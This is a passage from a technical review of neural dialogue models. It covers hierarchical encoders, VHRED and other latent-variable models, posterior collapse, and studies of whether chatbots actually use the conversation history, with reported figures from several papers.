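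ReCoSa keeps a fixed vector for each utterance but replaces the context network with self-attention, so any two utterances are one step apart. Zhang and colleagues argued that a recurrent context network is biased towards recent utterances. To test this, they had three people mark which earlier utterances were relevant to each of 500 replies in Chinese customer-service chats. On a scale where higher numbers mean more distant utterances, HRAN's attention averaged 0.29, the human labels 0.40 and ReCoSa's attention 0.48. ReCoSa therefore put more weight on distant utterances than either HRAN or the human labels did.

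On the Ubuntu data, ReCoSa had a perplexity of 96.1, compared with 110.3 for HRAN. Judges preferred ReCoSa in 34% of cases and HRAN in 11%. The result did not fully hold in other settings. Lan and Wei could not get meaningful replies from the original code, and their modified ReCoSa scored below HRAN on most measures.

Lan and Wei traced HRAN's success to its attention over individual words. Adding this attention to HRED raised a learned score of reply quality from 58.8 to 66.4 on a dataset of everyday conversations. The better of the two flat models scored 64.2. In one example, a description of a video began with a man standing against a wall "when another man walks up", and four utterances later someone asked how many people were in the video. HRED gave the first utterance less than 1% of its attention and answered that there was one person. With word-level attention, it gave that utterance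 13% and answered that there were two. The correct answer depended largely on the word "another", which a summary of the sentence can easily omit.

### Simpler hierarchies and external memory

If HRED's advantage came from what its encoder learned to put in the utterance vectors, a much cruder encoder should do worse. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *The Lower The Simpler*, replaced the encoder with a formula that has no learned parameters,

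$$h_n=0.9\,h_{n-1}+x_n,$$

where $x_n$ is the list of numbers that represents word $n$. The result is a sum of the words in which earlier ones count for less. In a 15-word utterance, the first word has a weight of $0.9^{14}$, or 0.23. They also simplified the context network's gates to single numbers. The number of parameters fell from 28.2 million to 18.1 million and training time fell by more than half, yet perplexity on MovieTriples improved slightly, from 34.11 to 33.79. On Ubuntu chats, which averaged seven utterances, it improved from 46.29 to 45.55. Either the original encoder kept little more than this weighted sum, or perplexity barely registers what else it kept.

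In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Networks for Dialogue Coherence*, Donahue, Meng and Rumshisky (2019) kept the flat network but gave it a separate memory. They used a Neural Turing Machine, a network with a table of memory slots that it can read and overwrite. Their better model read from a table of 32 slots after every 20 tokens of an Ubuntu chat. In principle, a fact could stay in its slot unchanged while the hidden state changed.

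Adding the memory lowered the flat network's perplexity only from 69.36 to 68.50, while HRED scored 73.33. Donahue and colleagues trained each model for a single pass through the data, so longer training might have changed the ranking. That pass took more than two and a half days for the memory model. Their separate implementation of the flat network, without any memory, reached a perplexity of 62. Conversations were at most 200 tokens long, so a long-term memory had little opportunity to help.

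Donahue and colleagues described how to test coherence directly, by asking a chatbot twice, in different words, what it does for a living, but they did not run such a test themselves. The film chatbot of 2015 had failed this test when it claimed to be a lawyer and then a doctor.

### Why transformers replaced the hierarchy

The transformer shortens the path further than HRED does, and it does not have to compress each utterance first. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, compared how the two kinds of layer scale with the number of tokens $n$ and the size $d$ of the list of numbers that represents each token:

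| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path between two tokens | grows with $n$ | constant |
| Steps that must run one after another | grows with $n$ | constant |
| Computation | grows with $nd^2$ | grows with $n^2d$ |

In a transformer, the 135 steps of the ten-utterance example become one step per layer. A recurrent network has to finish one token before it starts the next, but a transformer can process all the tokens of a training conversation at once, which made it practical to train on much more text. On MovieTriples, more training text had helped far more than hierarchy.

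Self-attention also takes less computation than recurrence for short conversations. With 150 tokens and $d=512$, $n^2d$ is about 12 million and $nd^2$ about 39 million. At 5,120 tokens, self-attention takes ten times as much computation as recurrence. Early transformer chatbots therefore read only as many recent utterances as would fit. Dey, Desarkar and colleagues (2022) wrote in *DialoGen* that this simple method had nonetheless given the best results on almost every kind of dialogue task. They thought one reason was that the usual datasets contain few references to distant turns.

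Experiments with DialoGen show how much information a summary vector loses. DialoGen gives a pretrained transformer the text of four earlier utterances and a single vector that summarises the conversation. On everyday conversations, it had a BLEU score of 11.1 with both, 10.7 with only the text, and 6.6 with only the vector.

A hierarchy can still represent a long conversation with little computation, and some researchers rebuilt it from transformers. In *DialogBERT*, Gu, Yoo and Ha (2020) used one transformer to turn each utterance into a vector and another to relate the vectors. They trained the model to predict replies, reconstruct the vector of a hidden utterance, and put shuffled utterances back in order, so part of its training rewarded coherence directly. They reported better perplexity and human ratings than DialoGPT, a transformer that reads the history as one sequence. However,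 they limited the history to seven utterances of up to 30 words each, which a transformer can easily read as one sequence.

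## Stochastic latent variables, 2016 to 2019

HRED changed how a network reads the conversation history, but it still wrote each reply word by word, and its most probable replies were often generic. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, blamed word-by-word generation for the generic replies. They proposed VHRED, a version of HRED that first samples a latent variable (an unobserved list of random numbers) for the whole reply and then generates words to fit it.

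### The case for randomness above the word

An ordinary recurrent chatbot makes random choices only when it draws each word. Serban and colleagues argued that a randomly drawn word must fit closely with the words just before it, but only loosely with older words and words still to come, so training favours local patterns over the structure of the whole reply. A random choice made once per utterance would instead affect every word, and could represent a topic or mood. The version of *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* published at the AAAI conference in 2017 adds that a word-by-word model fixes the topic only when it generates the first word related to one, and may leave that topic at any later word.

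They also argued that, during training, the next word influences what the network learns more than later words do. The decoder's state has to help generate both, but gradients shrink with distance, so those from later words are weaker.

The first argument fails as a claim about what word-by-word models can express. Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies, "roast the chicken" and "grill the fish". One program tosses a coin to choose the dish and then writes the matching words. Another picks "roast" or "grill" with equal probability, writes "the", and then writes "chicken" after "roast" or "fish" after "grill". Both programs produce each reply half the time. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution that starts from a hidden choice has a word-by-word equivalent. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues had already used latent variables to generate single sentences in *Generating Sentences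 from a Continuous Space* (2015), and they accepted that a word-by-word model can express any distribution over sentences, though perhaps awkwardly.

But the second program works only if it still has access to "roast" when it writes the last word. A network whose state no longer held that word would produce "roast the fish" or "grill the chicken" half the time. The first program avoids this because it can check the coin at every step. The argument therefore still holds as a claim about learning, namely that a recurrent decoder may learn to follow a plan it receives at every word more easily than it learns to infer the plan from its own earlier words. A transformer can attend to "roast" directly, so it should gain less from receiving the plan.

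*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea modest support. Its experiments used small artificial tasks that require a random choice of plan, such as finding new connections in a graph of facts. Adding noise to a model's input worked about as well as drawing tokens at random from its output, and better in some conditions.

Neither argument is about memory across turns. VHRED draws a new latent variable for each utterance, and anything said in earlier turns still has to reach the decoder through HRED's context network. Serban and colleagues also tried conditioning each latent variable directly on the previous one, but this made training unstable.

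### How VHRED works

VHRED keeps HRED's encoder, context network and decoder. As before, $q_m$ is the vector for utterance $m$, and $s_{m-1}$ summarises the conversation before that utterance. To write utterance $m$, a small network turns $s_{m-1}$ into a mean and a variance for each entry of the latent variable $z_m$, and the program draws $z_m$ from the resulting normal distribution:

$$z_m\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_{\text{prior}}(s_{m-1}),\,\Sigma_{\text{prior}}(s_{m-1})\big).$$

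This distribution is the prior, because it uses only what is known before the reply. The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{prior}}$ is diagonal, which means that the entries of $z_m$ vary independently. The decoder then receives both $s_{m-1}$ and $z_m$ at every word:

$$P_\theta(U_m\mid z_m,U_{<m})=\prod_{n=1}^{N_m}P_\theta(w_{m,n}\mid z_m,U_{<m},w_{m,<n}).$$

In the dinner conversation, the user says she is nervous and wants to avoid the subject of her mother's house. A chatbot could reasonably sympathise, suggest something else to talk about, or return to the menu. Ideally, different values of $z_m$ would correspond to these options, and the decoder would follow one of them throughout the reply.

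Training is harder because real dialogues contain the words but not the latent variables. The probability of a real utterance is an average over all possible values of $z_m$:

$$P_\theta(U_m\mid U_{<m})=\int P_\theta(U_m\mid z_m,U_{<m})\,P_\theta(z_m\mid U_{<m})\,dz_m.$$

There is no practical way to compute this integral exactly. VHRED therefore has another network for use in training only. It reads the real reply as well as the history, by taking in $q_m$ and $s_{m-1}$, and produces a second normal distribution $Q(z_m\mid U_{\le m})$, the approximate posterior. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ turns the integral into an average over draws from $Q$:

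$$\log P_\theta(U_m\mid U_{<m})=\log \mathbb E_{Q}\!\left[\frac{P_\theta(U_m\mid z_m,U_{<m})\,P_\theta(z_m\mid U_{<m})}{Q(z_m\mid U_{\le m})}\right].$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside gives a lower bound:

$$\log P_\theta(U_m\mid U_{<m})\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{Q}\big[\log P_\theta(U_m\mid z_m,U_{<m})\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[Q(z_m\mid U_{\le m})\,\|\,P_\theta(z_m\mid U_{<m})\big].$$

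Training maximises the sum of this bound over all utterances. The first term, the reconstruction term, measures how well the decoder predicts the real reply when $z_m$ comes from a network that takes that reply as input. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is zero when they are identical and grows as $z_m$ carries more information about the reply that the history did not supply. Without this penalty, $z_m$ could pass the whole reply to the decoder during training. The decoder would then fail in a real conversation, where the reply does not exist yet and the program has to draw $z_m$ from the prior.

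Models with this kind of bound are called variational autoencoders. VHRED is a conditional variational autoencoder, because its prior depends on the conversation history.

Serban and colleagues borrowed two training techniques from Bowman and colleagues. They hid 25% of the preceding words the decoder normally uses to predict the next one, which made $z_m$ more useful to it. They also multiplied the KL term by a weight that rose from 0 to 1 over the first 60,000 batches of Twitter data, so that the network could start using $z_m$ before the full penalty applied. A variant whose decoder received only $z_m$, without the context network's summary, did worse because the whole history had to pass through the latent variable.

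### The human study

Serban and colleagues trained VHRED and its rivals on about 749,000 Twitter dialogues, with an average of 6.3 utterances and 94 words each. Online workers then read a conversation and two candidate replies, and chose the more appropriate reply or neither. The rivals were a flat LSTM, HRED, and TF-IDF, a retrieval chatbot based on word overlap. The table gives the percentage of judgments for VHRED and for its rival:

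| Rival | Short contexts: VHRED | Short contexts: rival | Long contexts: VHRED | Long contexts: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32.3 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 36.8 |
| HRED | 42.0 | 31.9 | 41.5 | 29.4 |
| TF-IDF | 51.6 | 17.9 | 47.9 | 11.7 |

The published AAAI version has the same figures as the 2016 version, but it defines a long context as one with at least 80 unique tokens rather than at least 80 tokens. A short context has at least 20 tokens and no stated maximum, so the short set could also include long conversations.

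VHRED's replies were often livelier. When a Twitter user asked "what's poppin in toronto homie", VHRED generated "nothing much. just chillin. what's good with you?" The LSTM and HRED both generated "something" followed by a row of exclamation marks.

The results suggest that VHRED improved against the LSTM in longer contexts mainly because of its hierarchy. It went from 10 points behind the LSTM with short contexts to 5 points ahead with long ones. Against HRED, which has the same hierarchy but no latent variable, its lead grew only from 10 points to 12, a change within the margin of error. The results therefore do not show that the latent variable helps most in long conversations. Some of the lead over HRED may also come from extra training, since VHRED started from the parameters of a fully trained HRED.

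The study also did not compare random sampling of the latent variable with random sampling of words. VHRED's replies began with a random draw of $z_m$, while the LSTM and HRED replies involved no random draws. Every model generated words using beam search, which kept the five most probable partial replies at each step. Serban and colleagues avoided sampling words at random because it was known to give poor replies and would have made the study more expensive.

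The raters judged a single reply to a conversation between people. Nobody conversed with VHRED, so the history never included its own replies. The study therefore could not show whether VHRED contradicted itself or compounded its earlier mistakes. Even the long contexts were about the length of an average Twitter dialogue in the data.

In one automatic test, each model generated three utterances in a row, and Serban and colleagues compared their average word vectors with those of the real continuation. VHRED scored 0.689 on Twitter and 0.777 on chats about Ubuntu, while HRED scored 0.646 and 0.742. When the models generated only one utterance, HRED did better on Ubuntu, scoring 0.577 to VHRED's 0.542. These scores reflect shared topic, so a reply that contradicts an earlier one can still score well.

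### Posterior collapse

A latent variable helps only if the decoder uses it, but decoders often learn to ignore it during training, a failure called posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines this as a state in which the approximate and true posteriors both equal the prior for every input. The latent variable is then noise unrelated to the reply.

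A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose $z_m$ is a single number with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1. If the posterior has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the KL penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the penalty is 0.82. If knowing $z_m$ makes each word of a ten-word reply 5% more probable, the reconstruction term rises by $10\ln1.05$, or 0.49, so using $z_m$ lowers the bound by 0.33. Training will then push $\mu$ towards 0 and $\sigma$ towards 1, where the penalty disappears. If $z_m$ made each word 10% more probable, the reconstruction term would rise by 0.95, and using $z_m$ would raise the bound.

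Early in training, $z_m$ carries little useful information, while the previous words already predict the next one well. The decoder learns to rely on those words, and the posterior moves to the prior, which avoids the penalty. Bowman and colleagues observed that almost no training signal then passes through $z_m$, so the decoder keeps ignoring it.

Because the word-by-word program is equivalent to the coin-tossing one, a decoder that has learned the true distribution of replies without $z_m$ cannot raise the bound by using it. Bowman and colleagues found a similar pattern on newspaper sentences, measuring the average negative log-probability of a sentence (lower is better). An ordinary recurrent model scored 100 and their latent-variable model 101, of which the KL penalty was only 2. The latent variable helped only when they hid all previous words from both decoders. The ordinary model then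 scored 135 and the latent-variable model 125, of which the penalty was 15.

Shen, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Variational Encoder-Decoders in Dialogue Generation*, identified another pressure towards collapse. The gap between the bound and the real log-probability is the KL divergence between $Q$ and the true posterior. If the decoder ignores $z_m$, the true posterior is the prior, a normal distribution that $Q$ can match exactly. If the decoder uses $z_m$, the true posterior is a more complicated distribution that $Q$ can't match, so a gap remains. The objective can therefore favour ignoring a latent variable that would have improved the predictions.

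VHRED's training aids were not always enough. In *A Hierarchical Latent Structure for Variational Conversation Modeling*, Park, Cho and Kim (2018) trained VHRED on film dialogue with both aids, and its KL term still fell steadily towards zero. Hiding 50% or 75% of the words only slowed the fall. They blamed the strength of the hierarchical decoder and the sparsity of the data. Because a given conversation history rarely occurs more than once in a dataset, they argued, the network sees only one reply to it and can memorise the pair.

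They then removed the decoder's direct access to the history, so that it had to use $z_m$. The KL term still fell to zero, because the priors shrank almost to single points. The latent variable had become a fixed function of the history, so it could not represent a choice between replies. These experiments used film and Ubuntu dialogues, so they do not show that the VHRED in the Twitter study had collapsed.

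### Conditional variational autoencoders for dialogue

In *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) built a similar model and compared utterance-level randomness with word-level randomness more directly. They trained it on transcripts of about 2,300 telephone conversations. Their model drew a latent variable at random and then always chose the most probable next word, while a hierarchical baseline without a latent variable drew each word at random.

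Zhao and colleagues collected several acceptable replies to each history, mostly from other conversations on the same topic, and labelled every reply with its dialogue act, such as a statement, a yes-answer or a listener's "uh-huh". Adding the latent variable raised recall, the share of acceptable replies whose act appeared among the model's replies, from 0.514 to 0.604. It lowered precision, the share of the model's replies whose act matched an acceptable one, from 0.736 to 0.704. The latent variable therefore gave a wider range of replies but made them slightly less appropriate. The comparison is approximate, since a program with 77% accuracy assigned the labels and another with 71% accuracy selected most of the acceptable replies.

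To prevent collapse, they added a bag-of-words loss, which requires the latent variable and the history to predict all the words of the reply at once, without regard to order:

$$\log P(\text{words of }U_m\mid z_m,U_{<m})=\sum_{n=1}^{N_m}\log f_{w_{m,n}}(z_m,U_{<m}).$$

Here $f_w$ is the probability that a small extra network gives to word $w$. The network's input doesn't include the earlier words of the reply, so it can't predict words from local patterns, and $z_m$ has to carry information about the content. On the newspaper sentences that Bowman and colleagues had used, the KL term was 0.05 with no training aid, 2.02 with a gradually increasing KL weight, 7.41 with the bag-of-words loss and 15.94 with both.

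Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2018), in *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, gave a conditional variational autoencoder a second variable to control coherence. They defined coherence as the similarity between the average word vectors of the reply and of the previous three turns, and set the variable to a high value when generating replies. They also trained on film subtitles that scored highly on this measure, which raised the data's average score from 0.39 to 0.80. The measure captures topic but not facts, so after a conversation about nuts and dessert, a reply suggesting almond cake would probably score well whatever the speakers had said about either.

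### A latent variable for the whole conversation

Park and colleagues' own remedy, the variational hierarchical conversation RNN (VHCR), adds a latent variable $z^{\text{conv}}$ that stays the same throughout a conversation. Its prior is a standard normal distribution that does not depend on the history, so it avoids the problem of having only one reply per history. It sets the context network's starting state and then feeds into every later step, including the prior for each utterance's own latent variable:

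$$z^{\text{conv}}\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad z_m\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(s_{m-1},z^{\text{conv}}),\,\Sigma(s_{m-1},z^{\text{conv}})\big).$$

During training, they also replaced 25% of the utterance vectors with a generic vector, which made it harder for the context network to memorise replies. Doing the same with VHRED did not stop it from collapsing, so the conversation-level variable was needed as well.

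Their results on Ubuntu chats show that a high KL term does not by itself make a model better. The table gives the average negative log-probability per word, where lower is better. For the models with latent variables, the figure is an upper bound on this value and includes the KL term.

| Model | Negative log-probability | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| HRED | 3.766 | none |
| VHRED | 3.767 | 0.113 |
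| VHRED with word dropping | 3.824 | 0.461 |
| VHRED with bag-of-words loss | 4.237 | 2.022 |
| VHCR | 3.951 | 0.756 |

HRED predicted the real replies best. Adding the bag-of-words loss made the latent variable carry the most information but gave the worst predictions, because the extra loss conflicts with the original objective.

Nevertheless, human raters, who again judged single replies, preferred VHCR's on the Ubuntu data, by 52.9% to 42.2% against HRED and by 48.1% to 40.1% against VHRED with word dropping. On film dialogue, VHCR and HRED were nearly tied, at 28.5% and 28.2%.

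The conversation-level variable seems to have encoded tone and form. When Park and colleagues moved $z^{\text{conv}}$ gradually from one random value to another, the generated film dialogue changed from friendly to hostile. When they held it fixed and varied the utterance-level variables, every conversation in one set of examples opened with a question beginning with "where". A stable tone is part of coherence, but it would not help a chatbot remember facts such as an allergy.

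A separate comparison casts doubt on whether these models were more coherent than HRED. Shen, Feng and Zhan (2019), in *Modeling Semantic Relationship in Multi-turn Conversations with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, had seven postgraduate students score replies from 1 to 5. In technical chats about Ubuntu, latent variables made replies more informative but less relevant to what had come before. HRED scored 2.96 for coherence, compared with 2.52 for VHRED and 2.42 for VHCR. For informativeness, HRED scored 2.89, compared with 3.24 for VHRED and 2.99 for VHCR. On film dialogue, all three scored between 3.02 and 3.13 for coherence.

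Shen, Feng and Zhan's model added a latent variable for the topic shared by the last message and the reply. It scored 3.39 for coherence on Ubuntu and 3.43 on films, the best result on both. The test used only 100 examples, from conversations cut to at most ten utterances of 15 words each.

### Plans made of words

A latent variable is hard to train partly because nobody observes it. In *Multiresolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, Serban, Klinger and colleagues (2016) replaced it with a plan that a program can extract from real utterances. In one version, the plan lists the utterance's nouns in order, plus a marker for its tense. For "my nephew is allergic to nuts", it would be a present-tense marker, "nephew" and "nuts". In another version, made for Ubuntu chats, the plan lists software names and technical actions such as "install".

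If $c_m$ is the plan for utterance $m$, the model gives a dialogue and its plans the probability

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M}P_\theta(c_m\mid c_{<m})\,P_\theta(U_m\mid U_{<m},c_{\le m}).$$

One HRED generates the next plan from the earlier plans, and another generates the utterance from the earlier utterances and all the plans so far. The training data contain both the words and the plans, so training can maximise the exact log-probability. This requires no approximate posterior, so posterior collapse cannot occur.

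On Ubuntu, the researchers measured how well the actions and software names in each generated reply matched those in the real one, using F1 scores out of 100. They also asked five people to rate relevance from 0 to 4:

| Model | Actions | Software names | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRED | 4.34 | 2.22 | 1.01 |
| VHRED | 4.63 | 2.53 | not rated |
| HRED given past actions and names | 5.46 | 2.44 | 0.75 |
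| Multiresolution, nouns | 4.04 | 6.31 | 1.32 |
| Multiresolution, actions and names | 11.43 | 3.72 | 1.04 |

The third model could read the actions and software names in earlier utterances but did not generate a plan for its own reply. Since it did little better than HRED, most of the gain must have come from generating the plan first. On Twitter, the noun version scored an F1 of 4.63 for matching the nouns in the real reply, compared with 0.46 for VHRED. These results favour an explicit plan over a latent one, but even the best relevance score was only a third of the maximum.

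A plan made of nouns also leaves out much of what coherence depends on. The words "nephew" and "nuts" do not specify that the nephew must avoid nuts, so the model still has to get that from the earlier utterance.

### After 2019

To prevent posterior collapse, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away*, rescaled the posterior's parameters so that the average KL term across a dataset could not fall to zero. They reported better results than strong word-by-word models on several tasks, including dialogue generation.

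Other models added latent variables to pretrained transformers, whose decoders can attend to the entire input and so need these variables even less. *DialogVED* (2022) did this for dialogue and still needed the bag-of-words loss. It also used free bits, a method that stops rewarding the network for reducing the KL term of any entry of $z$ below a set minimum.

Mainstream chatbot development went on without utterance-level latent variables. Large pretrained models produced varied, fluent replies while still sampling one token at a time, which weakened the original reason for adding a latent variable. The idea continues in other research on language models. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes variational autoencoders built from pretrained transformers, which researchers use to control properties of generated sentences. The model in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion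 Language Model* (2026) generates a latent representation of a text by gradually removing noise and then decodes it into tokens, much as VHRED samples a latent variable before generating a reply. The model in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) samples latent states inside the layers of a transformer, which makes the randomness local again.

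## Tests of whether models use the conversation history, 2016 to 2019

Researchers built HRED and its successors to make better use of the conversation history, but most of the scores they reported did not measure whether the models did so. In 2016, researchers began checking those scores against human judgment, and later tested how much a model's predictions depend on the history.

### Automatic scores and human judgment

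BLEU and similar scores measure how closely a reply resembles the one a person gave. This suits translation better than dialogue, because a message usually has many good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests seeing a film. The real answer was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." An equally reasonable reply from a model, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", gets a BLEU score of 0.

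To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. They used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu chats, with five replies to each: one from HRED, two from retrieval chatbots, one from a person and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 means the score ranked the replies exactly as the volunteers did and 0 means no relation.

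| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (single words and pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (longest shared sequence) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of average word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on Ubuntu. With only 100 replies per dataset, the study could have missed a weak relation, but not one nearly as strong as the agreement between the two halves of the raters. The best result on Twitter, a correlation of 0.36 for BLEU-2, fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words from the replies.

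This weakens some of the evidence for hierarchical and latent-variable models. HRED's lead over a flat network on Ubuntu was measured by BLEU, and VHRED's lead over HRED for three-utterance continuations was measured by the similarity of average word vectors. Liu and colleagues give an example of word vectors misleading, in which the reply "i'm just so happy for you" scored well in a Twitter conversation about one speaker's sadness, probably because "happy" has a similar vector to "welcome", a word in the real reply.

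None of these scores takes the earlier turns into account, so they cannot detect a contradiction. Later researchers trained separate programs to do that.

### How far back an LSTM looks

Perplexity does depend on the history, because the model predicts each word from it. One can therefore damage the history in a controlled way and see whether the predictions get worse. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, did this with LSTM language models trained on news and Wikipedia articles. If $\delta$ is the damage, such as deleting or shuffling words, they measured

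$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\log P_\theta(w_n\mid w_{<n})-\log P_\theta(w_n\mid\delta(w_{<n}))\big],$$

which is the average drop in the log-probability of the real next word.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that LSTM language models used about 200 tokens of context. Cutting the context to the last 150 tokens for news, or 250 for Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only about 1%. Word order mattered over a much shorter distance. Shuffling words within a 20-token stretch had little effect beyond the 20 most recent tokens, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random ones made predictions worse, so the models still used the words but not their order. The researchers concluded that an LSTM represents distant text only as a rough topic. That is not enough for a chatbot to know that a guest must avoid nuts.

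The distance also depended on the word being predicted. Text more than 50 tokens back did not help predict common words, while predicting rare words required more than 200 tokens of context. Predicting determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 tokens.

### Damaging the conversation history

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019), Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues applied this method to chatbots. They trained three models on ordinary dialogues: an LSTM encoder-decoder, the same model with attention, and a transformer. At test time, they damaged the history and measured how much the perplexity on the real replies rose.

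The researchers altered the conversation history in ten ways. Five changes affected whole utterances: keeping only the last one, shuffling them, reversing their order, removing the first, and removing the last. The other five affected the words within every utterance: deleting 30% of them at random, deleting all verbs, deleting all nouns, shuffling the words, and reversing their order.

Two of the four datasets consisted of casual conversation. DailyDialog came from a website for English learners, and Persona Chat from online workers who each played an assigned character. In MutualFriends, two people had to work out which friend they had in common. The bAbI dialogues were artificial restaurant bookings. The table shows the original perplexity and how much four kinds of damage added to it, averaged over five training runs:

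| Dataset and model | Original | Last utterance only | Utterances shuffled | Utterances reversed | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, LSTM | 32.90 | 1.70 | 3.35 | 4.04 | 3.37 |
| DailyDialog, LSTM with attention | 29.65 | 4.76 | 2.54 | 3.31 | 2.82 |
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | 3.28 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Persona Chat, LSTM | 43.24 | 3.27 | 6.29 | 13.11 | 1.29 |
| Persona Chat, LSTM with attention | 42.90 | 4.44 | 6.70 | 11.61 | 2.03 |
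| Persona Chat, transformer | 40.78 | 1.90 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| MutualFriends, LSTM | 14.17 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 0.31 |
| MutualFriends, LSTM with attention | 10.60 | 32.13 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 2.35 |
| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | 20.11 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 0.07 |
| bAbI, LSTM | 1.28 | 1.31 | 43.61 | 40.99 | 0.09 |
| bAbI, LSTM with attention | 1.06 | 9.14 | 41.21 | 34.32 | 0.25 |
| bAbI, transformer | 1.07 | 4.06 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

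Most of the increases in perplexity are small given how severely the conversation history was damaged. Shuffling the words of every past utterance in DailyDialog barely affected the transformer. Removing the opening utterance, which contained the allergy in the dinner conversation, changed perplexity by less than 0.5 in eight of the nine comparisons outside bAbI.

Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models left much of the information available to them unused. They suggested that transformers treat the history as an unordered collection of words, and that recurrent models might capture the flow of a conversation better because they were more sensitive to the order of utterances.

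The second suggestion is doubtful. The transformer predicted real replies better than the plain LSTM on all four datasets, and at least about as well as the LSTM with attention, so whatever the recurrent models gained from order did not make them better predictors. They may react to reordering partly because they read utterances in sequence, so reversing the conversation makes them read the oldest utterance last, as if it were the latest message. On Persona Chat, reversing the utterances worsened the LSTM's score by 13.11, while removing the latest message altogether worsened it by 6.10.

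### Does insensitivity mean that a model ignores the history?

The MutualFriends results show that these transformers could use earlier utterances when the task required it. The transformer's perplexity rose from 10.63 to 30.74 when it was given only the last utterance. The plain LSTM's perplexity rose little, but it was already higher with the full history, which suggests that the LSTM had failed to use that history. A small rise is harder to interpret in casual conversation.

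One reason is that perplexity averages over every word, so a few serious errors may barely raise it. On DailyDialog, shuffling the words raised the transformer's average negative log-probability by only 0.0052 per token. The average would rise by that much if the probability of one word in every 420 fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rest stayed the same. If replies averaged 15 words, one reply in 28 would be seriously damaged.

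*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a transformer with 490 million parameters that could read 8,192 tokens. On old books, giving the model more than about 2,000 tokens of context did not improve its overall perplexity, but it did make words easier to predict if they had last appeared further back than that. When the researchers changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" in one novel, the model gave the correct numeral in the real Chapter V heading, 2,300 tokens later, a probability more than 20,000 times lower.

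Researchers have since adjusted perplexity to allow for this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes LongPPL, which counts only tokens whose prediction depends on the context. Unlike ordinary perplexity, it correlates well with performance on tasks that involve long texts.

Another reason is that many replies do not depend on distant turns. *CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2024) examined FaithDial, a dataset in which a chatbot answers questions from a supplied text. Giving a model only the last three turns instead of the whole history lowered its BLEU score from 15.5 to 15.3. The researchers then rewrote some of the conversations so that the answer depended on an earlier turn. In one, the user mentions that her sister is a baker in France and later asks which other country has good opportunities for bakers. The supplied text covers both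 France and Germany, so the chatbot needs the earlier turn to rule out France.

Human judges found 13% of the answers from a model trained on FaithDial correct when the question depended on earlier messages, compared with 21% when the last message contained everything needed. The model did neglect the history, but the original test could not show that this mattered. ChatGPT, which was not trained on FaithDial, scored 56% on the first kind of question and 66% on the second.

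A model may also use the content of a text without needing its order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether large models could still extract answers from written reasoning after its lines were randomly shuffled. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 were exactly as accurate with the lines shuffled as with them in order, although the shuffled lines still contained information that helped them. Sankar's test of utterance order cannot distinguish a model that uses the content of utterances but not their order from one that ignores the utterances.

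### Damage and unfamiliar input

A large rise in perplexity is ambiguous too. A model trained only on normal text may do badly on scrambled text because it is unfamiliar, even if the scrambling removed nothing the model needed. This could explain much of the LSTM's rise in perplexity on bAbI, from 1.28 to nearly 45. The bookings in bAbI are artificial and follow a regular pattern, so a shuffled one is unlike anything in the training data.

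O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two effects by training a new model for each kind of damage. They used the design of GPT-2, an early large language model, and Wikipedia articles. If $L$ is a trained model's average negative log-probability on new text, the share of useful information that the damage removes is

$$A=\frac{L_{\text{damaged}}-L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

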